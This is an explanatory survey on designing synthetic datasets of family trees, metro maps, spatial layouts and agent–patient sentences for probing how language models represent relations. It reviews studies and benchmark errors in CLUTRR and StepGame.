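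Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, tested whether a language model learns relations of this kind. They generated 1,000 families of 10 people each, with 36 facts per family and eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. Each fact was a bare string such as "Kyle Francis Barton wife Katrina Francis Barton". For half the families, they withheld all 12 facts about fathers and mothers. They trained small models of about 206 million parameters from scratch on the remaining facts, with each family's facts arranged in 1,000 different orders, and tested the models on the withheld facts.

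All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Those trained with little weight decay, a penalty that pushes a network's weights towards zero, consistently failed to supply the missing facts. With more weight decay, some models still failed, while others got almost every missing fact right. The failures are examples of the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "B is A's son" can't work out that A is B's parent.

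Kim and colleagues then compared a model that had escaped the curse with one that had not. For each relation $r$, they fitted a matrix $M_r$ to the activations $s$ and $o$ of two people, so that the score

$$s^{\top} M_r\, o$$

would be 1 if the relation held between them and 0 if it did not. In the middle layers of the successful model, these matrices picked out the right person more than 95% of the time in families that the probe had not seen. Knowing the family and the relation but not the person would give only one in three. In the unsuccessful model, accuracy stayed low in every layer.

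They also tried representing each relation as a fixed step from one person to another, as the polar code does. In the successful model, this worked only for husband and wife, and accuracy was near zero for the other six relations. The argument about siblings predicts the failure for father and mother, since a fixed step can't take two different children to the same parent. Son and daughter fail for the same reason, since two parents share each child. The argument doesn't rule out fixed steps for brother and sister, because each sister in the families that Kim and colleagues print has exactly one brother, but the model evidently didn't use them there either.

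The successful model's matrices could also be combined. Multiplying those for husband and mother gave a good matrix for father, and transposing the matrix for husband, which swaps its rows and columns, gave one for wife. None of the tests involved grandparents, so they don't show whether the model distinguishes a father's mother from a mother's father.

Part of this regularity comes from the dataset. Both printed families have two pairs of grandparents, each with a son and a daughter. A son from one side marries a daughter from the other, and the couple also has a son and a daughter. The constant counts of people, facts and candidate answers suggest that all 1,000 families share this structure. If so, every question has a single answer and no one has two brothers or two sisters, so the many-to-many problem never arises. The models would then have had to generalise only to new names, not to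 new family structures.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the structure affected how models update related facts by changing one fact at a time, giving a wife a different husband. Models with a clear matrix structure tended to update the children's father as well. Models without it learned the new husband but almost never updated the facts that follow from the change, and the edit damaged more of their unrelated knowledge. It is not yet known whether large pretrained models contain such matrices, or whether any model builds them for a family it has only read about in a prompt.

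### Learning what inverses and symmetric relations mean

A generator that swaps "father of" for "son of" assumes the model knows how the two are related. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how much training a model needs to learn such a relationship. Each of their graphs has three people and seven facts. Two facts form an inverse pair, such as father and son, two state a symmetric relation, such as friend, in both directions, and three give people's jobs. Each name combines three invented parts, which allows a million combinations. The generator writes each fact in one of four sentence forms and shuffles the sentences.

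They trained models from scratch on such texts and then prompted them with new names, as in "A is the father of B. B is the son of". With 2,000 training graphs, the models almost never completed these prompts correctly. With more graphs, accuracy rose abruptly and eventually exceeded 95%. Even a two-layer model reached about 85% with enough graphs. Rewording the same 2,000 graphs in more ways did not help, which suggests that adding new graphs helps a model learn a relation more than rewording existing ones.

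The dataset keeps the task simple by ignoring gender. The inverse of "father" is always "son", and the inverse of "uncle" is always "niece", so a model needs only one inverse for each word. The dataset also has no chains of relations, so it tests only inverses and symmetry, unlike the kinship benchmark CLUTRR, which is built around such chains.

Zhu and colleagues disagree with Kim and colleagues about the reversal curse. They asked for the same fact with "A is the father of who?", which follows the order of the training sentence, and with "Who is the father of B?", which reverses it. Accuracy was far lower for the reversed question. The drop was just as large for symmetric relations, which use the same word in both directions, so they attribute it to word order rather than a failure to understand inverses. For jobs, which the training text stated in both orders, the gap nearly disappeared.

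The two findings may be compatible. Zhu and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 0.1, well within the range where Kim's models also failed. Kim's models needed much stronger weight decay to overcome word order and name a parent after learning only the sentence that put the parent first. Both studies concern facts stored during training. When the facts are in the prompt, the model can look back at both names, and the usual precaution is to vary which name comes first, as Diego-Simón and colleagues do.

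### Invented maps and real ones

Real metro systems have branches, loops and lines that share track, which a simple generator rarely produces. They are also far larger. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tests whether language models could run ticket machines in six real systems, from Doha with 37 stations to Beijing with 414. A probe on the full Beijing map would have to get 85,491 pairs of stations right, compared with ten on the map around the mall.

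The benchmark has 955 cases covering routes, fares, closures and passengers with special needs. A model receives the local rules in its prompt and can call tools, one of which plans routes. Hendriks designed the cases so that the prompt and the tools supply every fact needed. The one documented exception is a question about a rule on eating and drinking in Atlanta, which neither the prompt nor the tools contain.

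Seven models scored about the same on American transit systems as on the others, with average differences ranging from 2.6 points in favour of the others to 0.5 points in favour of the American ones, on a scale of 100. If the models had relied on what they already knew, they should have done better on the American systems, which English-language sources describe in more detail. Beijing and Taipei were among the highest-scoring systems. Each system had only about 40 test cases, so small differences mean little.

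This is reassuring about ticket machines but provides little evidence about whether models remember real maps, because the route planner handles the part of the task where memory would help. A fixed script that called the tools in order, without a language model, scored 93.5 on routing, only about four points below the best of the seven models. For the same reason, a high score is no evidence that a model has built an internal representation of the network.

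Removing the map tests more directly whether models are answering from memory. For *ReasonMap*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected transit maps from 30 cities and asked models that accept images to find routes between two stops. They then repeated the questions for some models without the map. On the short questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 27% with the map and 16% without it, while a reasoning model from ByteDance fell from 43% to 22%. Blind guessing is unlikely to explain these scores, because they give more weight to harder questions and an answer counts only if its lines, stops and changes are all valid. Feng and colleagues conclude that the models were drawing on knowledge from training. They also suspect that accuracy differed between maps of similar difficulty partly because some cities are more prominent than others.

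Memory would distort a probing experiment in a similar way. If a text describes part of the London Underground, a probe may recover links that the model learned in training rather than from the text. It may even recover links that the text omits, which would look like inference. Invented maps avoid this, although their landmarks can still carry associations from training. For instance, a model may associate airports with the ends of lines. Because Diego-Simón and colleagues assign names to stops at random, such associations can add noise but can't systematically reveal the map.

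A designer who wants realistic shapes can keep a real network and give its stations new names. A second version could shuffle the original names among the stations, so that memory of the real map would mislead the model. A large gap in performance between the two versions would show that this memory interferes strongly. The designer can also use the control from Feng and colleagues, which removes the description, keeps the list of stations, and checks that the probe's accuracy falls to chance.

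Real networks also need more checking than invented ones. An independent annotator examined 50 cases from Hendriks' benchmark and found all 38 expected routes to be correct, but the follow-up found closures defined by two stations that are not neighbours. Such a closure removes no link from the graph, so in two cases the expected route ran through track that the text described as closed. Hendriks also found that the generator did not choose consistently between lines that share track, so running it again could produce different routes. In a probing dataset, shared track would give one pair of stations two relation types, so the sampler has to either exclude this case or record both types.

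## Generating texts about who did what to whom

In the last of the five domains, people follow or help one another. Its texts depend on the difference between what people do and where their names stand in a sentence. The agent of an action performs it, and the patient undergoes it. Linguists call these thematic roles, and they do not always match the grammatical positions of subject and object:

- The farmer helps the teacher.
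- The teacher is helped by the farmer.

In "The farmer helps the teacher" and "The teacher is helped by the farmer", the farmer is the agent and the teacher is the patient. The farmer is the subject of the first sentence, which is active, and the teacher is the subject of the second, which is passive. "The teacher helps the farmer" has the same words and grammar as the first sentence but reverses the roles. A model that always took the first person mentioned to be the helper would get both active sentences right and the passive one wrong.

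### People on a grid

Diego-Simón and colleagues name most of their 13 people by profession and word each relation type in both the active and the passive. For example, the generator chooses at random between "The pilot follows the teacher" and "The teacher is followed by the pilot".

The grid sampler puts following on one axis and helping on the other, so any spatial layout can become a social scene by changing the words. In the earlier five-object layout, "The ball is left of the plane" might become "The farmer follows the teacher", and "The ball is below the shirt" might become "The farmer helps the student". The path distances stay the same, and a perfect map's existence score still can't exceed 0.93.

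The shape of the graphs therefore cannot explain a difference in scores between the two domains for graphs of the same size. Type scores fall more steeply for thematic roles than for layouts as the number of entities grows. This may be because models learn in training that left, right, above and below form a plane, while nothing in training leads them to arrange following and helping that way. The difference may also come from the prompts, since the layout prompt mentions a grid and asks for coordinates, while the social prompt only asks the model to infer the interactions. Running both domains with equally neutral prompts would separate these explanations.

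### What the grid rules out

For "left of" and "below", the arithmetic of the grid is part of what the words mean. For "follows" and "helps", it is an extra assumption. Take four people on a square:

```
pilot  --follows-->  doctor
  ^                    ^
helps                helps
  |                    |
farmer --follows-->  teacher
```

Suppose the farmer follows the teacher and helps the pilot, and the teacher helps the doctor. These three links put the doctor one step to the right of the pilot, so the sampler adds a fourth link, in which the pilot follows the doctor. The meanings of the verbs don't require this link, because the first three could be true even if the pilot and the doctor had never met.

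The grid also excludes many ordinary situations. Two people can't help each other, and nobody can both follow and help the same person. Nobody can help two people, because a cell has only one neighbour in each direction. Three people and two links allow 48 possible graphs, since there are three choices for the person in the middle and four kinds of link to each of the others. The sampler can produce 36 of them. It can't produce the 12 in which the middle person has the same relation to both of the others, as when a doctor helps two people.

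Diego-Simón and colleagues impose this restriction deliberately. A high score shows that a model's activations can represent a social scene on a plane when the scene fits on one, but not that models represent social relations this way in general.

Texts about who did what to whom also support fewer inferences than descriptions of a layout. If the ball is left of the plane and the plane is left of the coin, we can infer that the ball is left of the coin. But if the farmer follows the teacher and the teacher helps the doctor, we can't infer anything about how the farmer and the doctor are related. They are still two links apart in the answer key's graph, but that distance doesn't describe a relation between the two people.

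A high type score shows that the activations distinguish the helper from the person helped. It doesn't establish whether they contain a general code for agents, shared by all verbs, and the polar probe is badly suited to testing this. For each "follows" link, the probe's training target is a cosine of 1 with the direction for following and 0 with the direction for helping. If agents of both verbs had something in common, the two directions would partly align, and training would penalise the probe for it. Testing on the held-out wordings, "pursue" and "assists", doesn't resolve the question because they are near-synonyms of the originals. A better test would be to train a probe to find the agent of "helps" and apply it to "follows".

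### Sentence pairs that separate roles from grammar

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the influence of roles and grammar on four models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon. All four had learned only to predict words, without later training on human preferences. The sentences were reversible, meaning either participant could plausibly perform the action. A non-reversible sentence such as "The ball was kicked by the boy" is a poor test of whether a model uses grammar, because common sense is enough to identify the agent.

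The first experiment started from 94 active sentences, each with four variants. For "The lawyer saved the author", they were:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles | The attorney rescued the writer. | The author was saved by the lawyer. |
| Reversed roles | The author saved the lawyer. | The attorney was rescued by the writer. |

The important comparison is between two variants of "The lawyer saved the author": the passive "The author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the roles, and "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses them but keeps the grammar. Denning and colleagues took one vector per sentence, usually the activation at the full stop, and measured how closely its direction matched that of the original sentence's vector. In all four models, the sentence with reversed roles was closer to the original than the passive was. They report the last layer, but the result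 held across layers.

They also asked 120 people to rate the similarity of such pairs from 1 to 100. Each person saw only one pair of each kind, mixed with unrelated pairs to keep them from noticing the pattern. Their ratings showed the opposite trend. They rated the passive as close to the original as the version with synonyms, and the reversed sentence as no closer than the one that changed words, roles and grammar together.

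The difference may arise partly because the passive adds "was" and "by", whereas reversing the roles only reorders the same words. A vector that mostly reflects wording will change more for the passive. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is also indirect, because they measured activations in the models but asked the participants for a judgement.

Roles might still occupy a part of the vector too small to affect overall similarity. In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for such a part by training a linear classifier to decide whether two sentences had the same or opposite roles. With only simple actives and passives, the classifier could have succeeded by checking whether the names had changed places and whether exactly one sentence contained "by". They therefore wrote each event in 12 constructions, including "The man gave the woman the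 milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". With both role assignments and 50 sets of words, this made 1,200 sentences. They trained the classifier on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, for all 66 ways of choosing the two.

Accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing would score 50%. The best result came from the fifth layer of GPT-2, with a confidence interval of 59% to 67%. Even at that layer, accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were held out, and about a third of the tests gave results at or below chance. The classifier had evidently learned something about particular constructions that did not carry over to others.

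The clearer result came from the attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others when a layer recomputes its vector. Denning and colleagues tested them only in BERT, where tokens can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. A classifier using the weights of a single head reached 79% accuracy, and this hardly changed with the number of grammatical differences between the two sentences. In that head, for most of the constructions, the verb gave more weight to the agent than to the patient, and patients gave more weight to agents than agents gave to patients.

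For comparison, about 70% of the human participants rated pairs with the same roles as more similar. They weren't asked to identify the roles, so this percentage doesn't measure their accuracy or show that the head was better than people at the task. The experiment also didn't show whether BERT uses what the head computes.

### Overall similarity and a trained subspace

These results seem to conflict with those of Diego-Simón and colleagues, whose probe recovered the roles well above chance. But overall similarity depends on everything in a vector, whereas a probe can learn to ignore most of it. Suppose a sentence's vector had only two numbers, the first 3 for active or −3 for passive, and the second 1 if the farmer is the agent or −1 if the teacher is. Then

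- "The farmer helps the teacher" is $(3, 1)$
- "The teacher is helped by the farmer" is $(-3, 1)$
- "The teacher helps the farmer" is $(3, -1)$

The cosine similarity is $(-9+1)/10 = -0.8$ between the first two vectors, which have the same meaning, and $(9-1)/10 = 0.8$ between the first and third, which have opposite meanings. A probe that uses only the second number in each vector still identifies the agent every time.

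A control experiment by Diego-Simón and colleagues supports this explanation. They measured distances and directions in the full activation space, without the trained projection, and both scores for thematic roles were close to chance. The information could be detected only after training had found a suitable subspace.

This doesn't explain why a trained classifier also did poorly in Denning's second experiment. The classifier's task was harder because it was tested on constructions it had never seen, while the polar probe was tested on the same active and passive templates it was trained on. The classifier also had only a single vector for the whole sentence, while the polar probe uses a separate vector for each person, taken at the names in the closing question.

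The activation at the full stop may be a poor place to look for roles. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder to reconstruct a sentence from that activation. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder succeeded every time at all the layers they tested in seven language models, so the vector does distinguish this sentence from "The poet helped the spy". They then approximated these vectors with Smolensky's tensor products, which bind each word to a role. For sentences with more varied grammar, roles that recorded a word's position in the sequence worked much better than roles that recorded its grammatical function. A vector organised mainly by word order would produce the pattern Denning and colleagues found, in which active sentences resembled other active sentences whoever the agent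 was.

Trained readouts also recover some role information from ordinary prose. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small models on Wikipedia articles and tested them with questions such as "Who took a walk?". A linear readout scored 36 to 45 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer when the models' main layers were frozen. The same readout on untrained layers scored 24 to 26, and training the whole model on the task raised the score to between 45 and 66. The token vectors could still adapt to the task, which partly explains the untrained score, so the gain over that score is the better measure of what the models had learned from text. Natural sentences also let a model infer roles from plausibility, which reversible sentences prevent.

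### Sentence structure or word order

To test whether a model relies on grammatical structure or on word positions, McCoy and colleagues edited the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They subtracted the vector for a word in one role and added the vector for the same word in another, then checked whether the model responded as if the word had moved. Two of their edits both move "popular" from fifth to eighth place:

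- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

These changes differ in structure because the first moves the adjective from a phrase attached to the subject to the object itself, while the second moves it from the object to a phrase attached to the object. Each edit would work equally well on the other's sentence if it only changed word positions, but would work only on its own sentence if it changed structure.

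McCoy and colleagues ran this comparison on two tasks, rewriting active sentences as passives and putting past-tense sentences into the present. They used prepositional phrases, as above, and relative clauses, as in "The miner who the careful professor stops advises the ambassador". In each cell below, the first figure is for sentences where the phrase or clause modifies the subject, and the second is for sentences where it modifies the object.

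| Task | Phrase or clause | Adjective moves | Success with own edit | Success with the other's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | prepositional | later | 100%, 94% | 0%, 0% |
| Passive | prepositional | earlier | 100%, 94% | 3%, 0% |
| Passive | relative | later | 100%, 99% | 0%, 3% |
| Passive | relative | earlier | 100%, 100% | 53%, 7% |
| Tense | prepositional | later | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
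| Tense | prepositional | earlier | 100%, 100% | 3%, 7% |
| Tense | relative | later | 98%, 100% | 4%, 38% |
| Tense | relative | earlier | 98%, 100% | 39%, 61% |

The edits clearly follow structure for prepositional phrases, but the evidence is more mixed for relative clauses. There, the wrong edit always did worse than the right one but still succeeded in as many as 61% of cases. Word order, or something closely related to it, probably accounts for part of the effect.

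The edits moved adjectives and never swapped an agent with a patient. The input sentences were also all active, even in the passive task, so every subject was an agent and the results can't show whether the model represents subjects or agents. A direct test would take an edit that swaps the farmer and the teacher in "The farmer helps the teacher" and apply it to "The teacher is helped by the farmer". The edit should reverse who helps whom in the passive sentence if it acts on agent and patient, but not if it acts on subject and object, because the teacher is already the subject.

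### A minimal balanced set

For one verb and two people, a balanced set needs four sentences:

| Sentence | Helper | First name | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer helps the teacher. | farmer | farmer | active |
| The teacher is helped by the farmer. | farmer | teacher | passive |
| The teacher helps the farmer. | teacher | teacher | active |
| The farmer is helped by the teacher. | teacher | farmer | passive |

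Each person is the helper twice and comes first twice. Guessing the helper from the first name alone, or from the voice alone, gives the right answer in two of the four sentences. Both together determine it, but a linear probe cannot combine them by itself. Let $x$ be 1 if the farmer comes first and −1 otherwise, and let $v$ be 1 for active and −1 for passive. Any weighted sum $ax + bv + c$ gives the two sentences in which the farmer helps a total of

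$$(a + b + c) + (-a - b + c) = 2c,$$

and the two in which the teacher helps also total $2c$. The first two scores therefore can't both lie above a threshold while the other two lie below it, and the probe gets at most three sentences right. If it gets all four, the network has already combined word order with voice. An untrained network might do this by accident, so the control with random weights is still necessary.

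The names should then rotate. Arranging the 13 people in a ring and pairing each with both neighbours gives 13 pairs and 52 sentences per verb. Each person appears in eight sentences, four times as the helper and four times as the person helped. A model may associate helping more with firefighters than with tourists, but guessing the helper from that association would be right only half the time.

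When a description has several links, choosing active or passive voice at random for each link balances the two only approximately. Diego-Simón and colleagues describe each training graph 20 times. With random choices, about one link in four would be split 13 to 7 or worse between active and passive. Writing the 20 descriptions as 10 pairs, with every voice reversed in the second of each pair, makes the split exactly even.

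The four sentences don't rule out the rule that the first name is the agent unless "by" appears. Two more constructions do:

- It is the teacher who the farmer helps.
- It is the farmer who the teacher is helped by.

The rule is wrong for both of these. Swapping the names as well expands the set to eight sentences, and the rule is right for only half of them.

Another way to defeat the rule is to choose verbs whose subjects have different roles. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (Merlo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of multiple-choice language puzzles, contrasts verbs of change, as in "The vase broke", with verbs that can drop their object, as in "The student read". Both sentences are active and have one noun, but the vase undergoes the event and the student performs it. *Building structured synthetic datasets*, an earlier description of the puzzles by Merlo, Samo and colleagues,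 includes verbs such as "load", which allow both "John loaded the truck with hay" and "John loaded hay onto the truck". Both sentences are active, but the object has a different role in each. Most of the wrong answers break a single rule, for example by making something other than the agent the subject of an active verb, so a model's mistakes show which rule it has missed.

Invented verbs would remove any associations from training, but they can also make low scores harder to interpret. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that BERT-family models that learned a new verb in active sentences did not extend it to the corresponding passives. A low score on the passives might then reflect an unfamiliar verb form rather than a failure to represent roles, so a designer who invents verbs should introduce each one in both voices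 before testing it.

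## Choosing names, relation words and sentence templates

A generator turns a graph into text by giving each node a name and each link a phrase. These words can reveal part of the answer before the model has read any description, and a badly written phrase can describe a different link from the one in the answer key.

### Picking and assigning names

Diego-Simón and colleagues use only single-token names, because a name split into several tokens would have several activations. The researcher would have to pick one or average them, which would create differences between entities that have nothing to do with the graph. Tokenization differs between models, so a designer has to check that every name is a single token in each model, with the same spaces and capitals as in the finished text.

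The generator assigns names to nodes at random for each graph. Otherwise the ball might usually be left of the plane, and a probe could learn this and score well on new texts without reading any relation from the model. The 13 objects in the layout pool form 78 pairs, and a layout can link each pair in four ways. With five objects each, the 30 training graphs would contain about 120 links, so roughly four in five pairs would be linked at least once in training. But a probe that memorized how a pair was linked would be right about that pair in a new graph only one time in four, no better than chance.

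A probe may still rely on peculiarities of those 13 words, so Diego-Simón and colleagues keep a second pool of 13, including *car*, *cat* and *dog*, only for testing. New names lower the scores more than new relation words do.

The two pools should be equally easy to read, which is hard to arrange for letters. The two letter pools together use the whole alphabet, and the second contains *a* and *i*, which are also common English words. A lower score on new letters may partly be due to confusing sentences such as "*a* is greater than *s*". The main family pool contains both Isabel and Isabella. If a model's initial vectors for two names are very similar, a probe may confuse the two people even if the model has processed the text correctly. Comparing the vectors at the first layer would identify such pairs.

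### What first names give away

Any name can go on any node of the grid, but in a family the mother needs a woman's name, so the generator can choose at random only among names of the right gender. Each name then rules out three of the dataset's six kinship terms, which is consistent with the high type scores in the model's first layers. Names don't help in the same way to predict whether two people are linked.

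The control with random weights doesn't measure this leak, because an untrained model doesn't group the men's names together. The control suggested for real metro maps works better here. It keeps the list of names but removes the description, so what the probe decodes from the list alone comes from the names, and only the improvement from adding the description back comes from the text.

### Relation words and their replacements

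Without the random choice between a link's two wordings, word order alone could reveal the direction. If every horizontal link used "left of", the first object in the sentence would always be the one on the left.

Diego-Simón and colleagues also hold back a second set of relation words for testing, to check that the probe doesn't depend on particular phrases. For example, "over" replaces "on top of". This test is fair only if each new phrase means the same as the old one, and some don't quite. "Offspring of" replaces both "son of" and "daughter of", so it doesn't give the child's sex. For metro maps, "one stop ahead of" seems to stand for "one stop after", but "ahead of" can also mean "before", as it does in a queue, and a model that read it that way would reverse the link. "Fewer than" is an odd way to compare two numbers. A drop in score on these phrases could come from unclear English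 rather than from a probe tied to its training words.

### Ordinary words and invented ones

A designer can avoid the associations of ordinary relation words by inventing new ones and defining them in the prompt. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) measures how much this lowers models' performance by wording each of 500 generated family graphs once with ordinary words and once with invented ones. In the ordinary version of one graph, Ben is a parent of Eric, and Julia and Ben are siblings. The question is what Julia is to Eric. The invented version defines *nuk* as "is a parent of" and *wug* as "are siblings", then gives nuk(Ben, Eric) and wug(Julia, Ben). Both versions include everyone's gender, and the answer to both is "aunt". The invented words change meaning between graphs, and in another graph *wug* means "is a parent of".

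Four models, two versions of Qwen3.8 from Alibaba and two of Gemma 4 from Google, had to answer without writing out any reasoning first:

| Model | Ordinary words | Invented words | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 26.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 5.4 |

Each of these gaps is very unlikely to be due to chance. Gemma 4 26B solved 135 graphs only in ordinary words and two only in invented words, and even for Qwen3.8-Max the counts were 32 and 5. But Qwen3.8-Max's gap comes mostly from the 66 graphs about great-aunts and great-uncles. Without them, it shrinks to 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

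The size of the first gap depends partly on scoring. Pashby counted any reply outside the 15 accepted answers as wrong, and Qwen3.8-27B often gave such replies. It gave an accepted word for 394 graphs in the ordinary version but only 253 in the invented one. Among those replies, accuracy was 82.0% in the ordinary version and 57.3% in the invented one, so a large difference remains, although the two figures cover different sets of graphs.

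For example, in one graph, Adam is married to Kevin, Iris is Kevin's parent, and the question is what Adam is to Iris. All four models correctly answered "son-in-law" in the ordinary version. In the invented version, three of them answered "husband", which is what Adam is to Kevin, and the fourth answered "brother-in-law".

Letting the models reason for up to 512 tokens nearly removed the gap between ordinary and invented words, mostly by improving results on the invented ones. Qwen3.8-27B scored 83.6% on ordinary words and 84.8% on invented ones, and both Gemma models scored above 98% on both. With a limit of 32 tokens, all four models did worse on invented words than with reasoning switched off, perhaps because the limit cut them off before they had finished.

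The gap also depended on how the model had to answer. On a harder set, in which the texts also described unrelated people, Gemma 4 31B had a gap of 35.6 points when it had to find the answer word unaided. Listing the 15 permitted answers in the prompt cut the gap to 4.0 points, and asking for a letter that stood for the answer cut it to 0.4. For Qwen3.8-27B, the list turned a gap of 11.6 points into an advantage of 9.8 for the invented words. The model may have understood more of the invented version than its unaided answers suggested. But the list also shows the model familiar kinship words, which could help it translate the definitions, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

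The paired versions have the same people, graph, question and correct answer. They differ in length, because only the invented version needs definitions, and in notation, because one version uses sentences and the other uses brackets. The order of the facts can differ too. The gap therefore measures the combined effect of these differences and the unfamiliar words. A third version could separate the effect of vocabulary by keeping the definitions and brackets but using familiar words, as in parent(Ben, Eric). If models did as well on this version as on plain sentences, the unfamiliar words would be the main cause of the gap.

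Pashby scored answers and didn't examine activations, so we don't know whether a probe would find the graph equally well in both versions. Until someone tests this, ordinary words are the safer choice for the main dataset, because a low probe score on invented words might only mean the model hadn't yet applied the definitions when it reached the names.

### Crowd-written stories in CLUTRR

Fixed templates sound mechanical, so some researchers pay people to write the sentences. For *CLUTRR*, Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) generate a random family and apply rules (for example, a father's father is a grandfather) until they have every relation in it. They then choose two family members and work backwards through the rules, replacing the relation between them with facts that imply it. They put these facts in the story and ask for the relation.

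Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, turned sets of one, two or three facts into short narratives. They wrote 6,016 paraphrases, about 19 for each combination of relations. Sinha and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders to reuse each paraphrase for other characters, and joined paraphrases to make longer stories. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and then phones his brother Boyd, who goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. The question is how Brett and Jim are related.

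They kept a fifth of the paraphrases for testing. The text-based models of 2019 did much worse than a network that received the graph directly, but the gap largely disappeared when the same paraphrases appeared in training and testing. New wording had therefore been the main obstacle, which they couldn't have discovered without holding out some paraphrases.

CLUTRR also shows how hard it is to remove gender from a text. Its names come from a list of 300 common men's and women's names, and a gendered name is enough to choose between "aunt" and "uncle", although Sinha and colleagues describe the names as uncorrelated with the task. In their own experiments they replaced the names with neutral tokens, which removed this cue, but four of the text-based models then did better when the test stories contained extra facts irrelevant to the question. One improved from 53% to 76%. Sinha and colleagues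 suggest that the extra sentences revealed people's gender, as words like "his" and "sister" would.

Some CLUTRR stories have more than one correct answer. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024) found several when they checked the stories by hand in *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*. In one, Hampton's father is Chester, and Hampton's sister Serena buys a tie for her grandfather Orville. Orville could be Chester's father or his father-in-law, because the text doesn't specify which side of the family he is on. A second story has the same ambiguity and also gives a grandfather the name Elizabeth.

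In a third example, Ellsworth and Nick are brothers, and Ellsworth's son has a grandmother called Daisie. Zhang and colleagues say Daisie could be Nick's "mother" or "mother-in-law". But if Daisie is the mother of Ellsworth's wife, she is Ellsworth's mother-in-law, not Nick's, so their revised answer needs checking too.

Other researchers have used automatic checks to find faults. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, had a language model translate each story into logical facts, and a program then worked out the answer. They found 16 errors in the data. Nine were extra sentences that named the wrong person, and five were graphs that contradicted themselves. The other two were a wrong label and an ambiguous sentence, which was meant to convey that two boys were brothers but called them someone's grandsons, so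 they could have been cousins.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a solver that works directly from the graphs and agrees with the label on 1,039 of 1,048 test stories. In the other nine, the benchmark's own rules lead to two different relations. However, the solver learned its rules from the benchmark's answers, so it shares them with CLUTRR's labels. It can find places where the rules conflict, but if they always put a grandfather on the father's side, the solver won't flag the story about Orville.

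*Less but Sufficient* (2026) describes a filter that drops such questions if they depend on any of four combinations of relations that step-parents or in-laws would make uncertain. A program's answer matched the label for 2,306 of the 2,307 remaining questions. A stricter version also requires that the answer still hold if siblings share only one parent. This leaves 330 questions, each with only two facts.

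### Template errors in StepGame

*StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) uses a similar method for spatial texts, partly to correct weaknesses in bAbI. The spatial tasks in bAbI use the same four names in every text. In the task on relative positions, 23.2% of test items also appear in the training set, and in the path-finding task, 80.2% of test items share their question and relevant sentences with a training item.

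Shi and colleagues showed workers a picture of two entities and asked them to describe where one was relative to the other. They repeated this in rounds, showing earlier answers and asking for different ones, until nobody produced a new phrasing. They then adapted each phrasing by hand to the other directions, producing 23 to 27 templates for each of eight directions. Each story describes a chain of up to ten links between entities named by letters. Ignoring differences in template, there are 10,400 possible stories with one link and over 23 million with two. Training and test items still overlapped for one-link stories, but not for longer chains.

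Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined 214 templates and found that 14 were wrong, including several that reversed the relation. For example, one template for "A is below B" produced "B is placed at the bottom of A". Another sentence placing one entity above and to the right of the other appeared in the lists for upper right, lower right and upper left.

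Li and colleagues blame the errors on weak quality control of the workers' answers, but the repeated sentence suggests that some arose later, when the researchers adapted phrasings from one direction to another. One template had "Object A" instead of a placeholder. Because A can also be an entity name, the resulting sentence looks like an ordinary fact about the wrong entity.

A wrong template affected 7.64% of the stories with one link and 54.29% of those with ten. The errors simply accumulate. If every sentence has a 7.64% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the share of ten-link stories with at least one wrong sentence is

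$$1 - (1 - 0.0764)^{10} \approx 0.548,$$

which is almost exactly what Li and colleagues counted. In the version of the test set with distracting sentences, the share rises to 74.21%. They repaired most of the templates, but some stories had to go because the sentence no longer revealed which relation the generator had intended.

A wrong sentence doesn't always change the answer, because it may concern entities that the question doesn't involve, or misstate the distance between two entities but not the direction. The errors therefore affected scores less than those percentages suggest, but still enough to mislead. Yang and colleagues had averaged about 91% on the original stories by having GPT-3 translate the sentences and a program calculate the answer. On the corrected stories, the same method got 998 out of 1,000 right, so nearly all of its apparent failures had been errors in the dataset.

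Models that had to answer by themselves still did poorly on long chains after the corrections. In a small test with 20 corrected stories of each length, GPT-4 got every one-link question right but only 25% of the ten-link questions. That was a real weakness of a 2023 model, and later models have largely overcome it. GPT-5 reached 81% on ten-link questions when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the original version. Their own method, which also leaves the calculation to a program, scored between 84% and 88% on those questions with five quite different models. Such similar scores suggest that the wrong labels limited how high any of the models could score, so a researcher would have learned little by comparing them.

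### Checking the generated texts

These failures suggest a routine for checking a new dataset, in which each step catches errors that the others miss.

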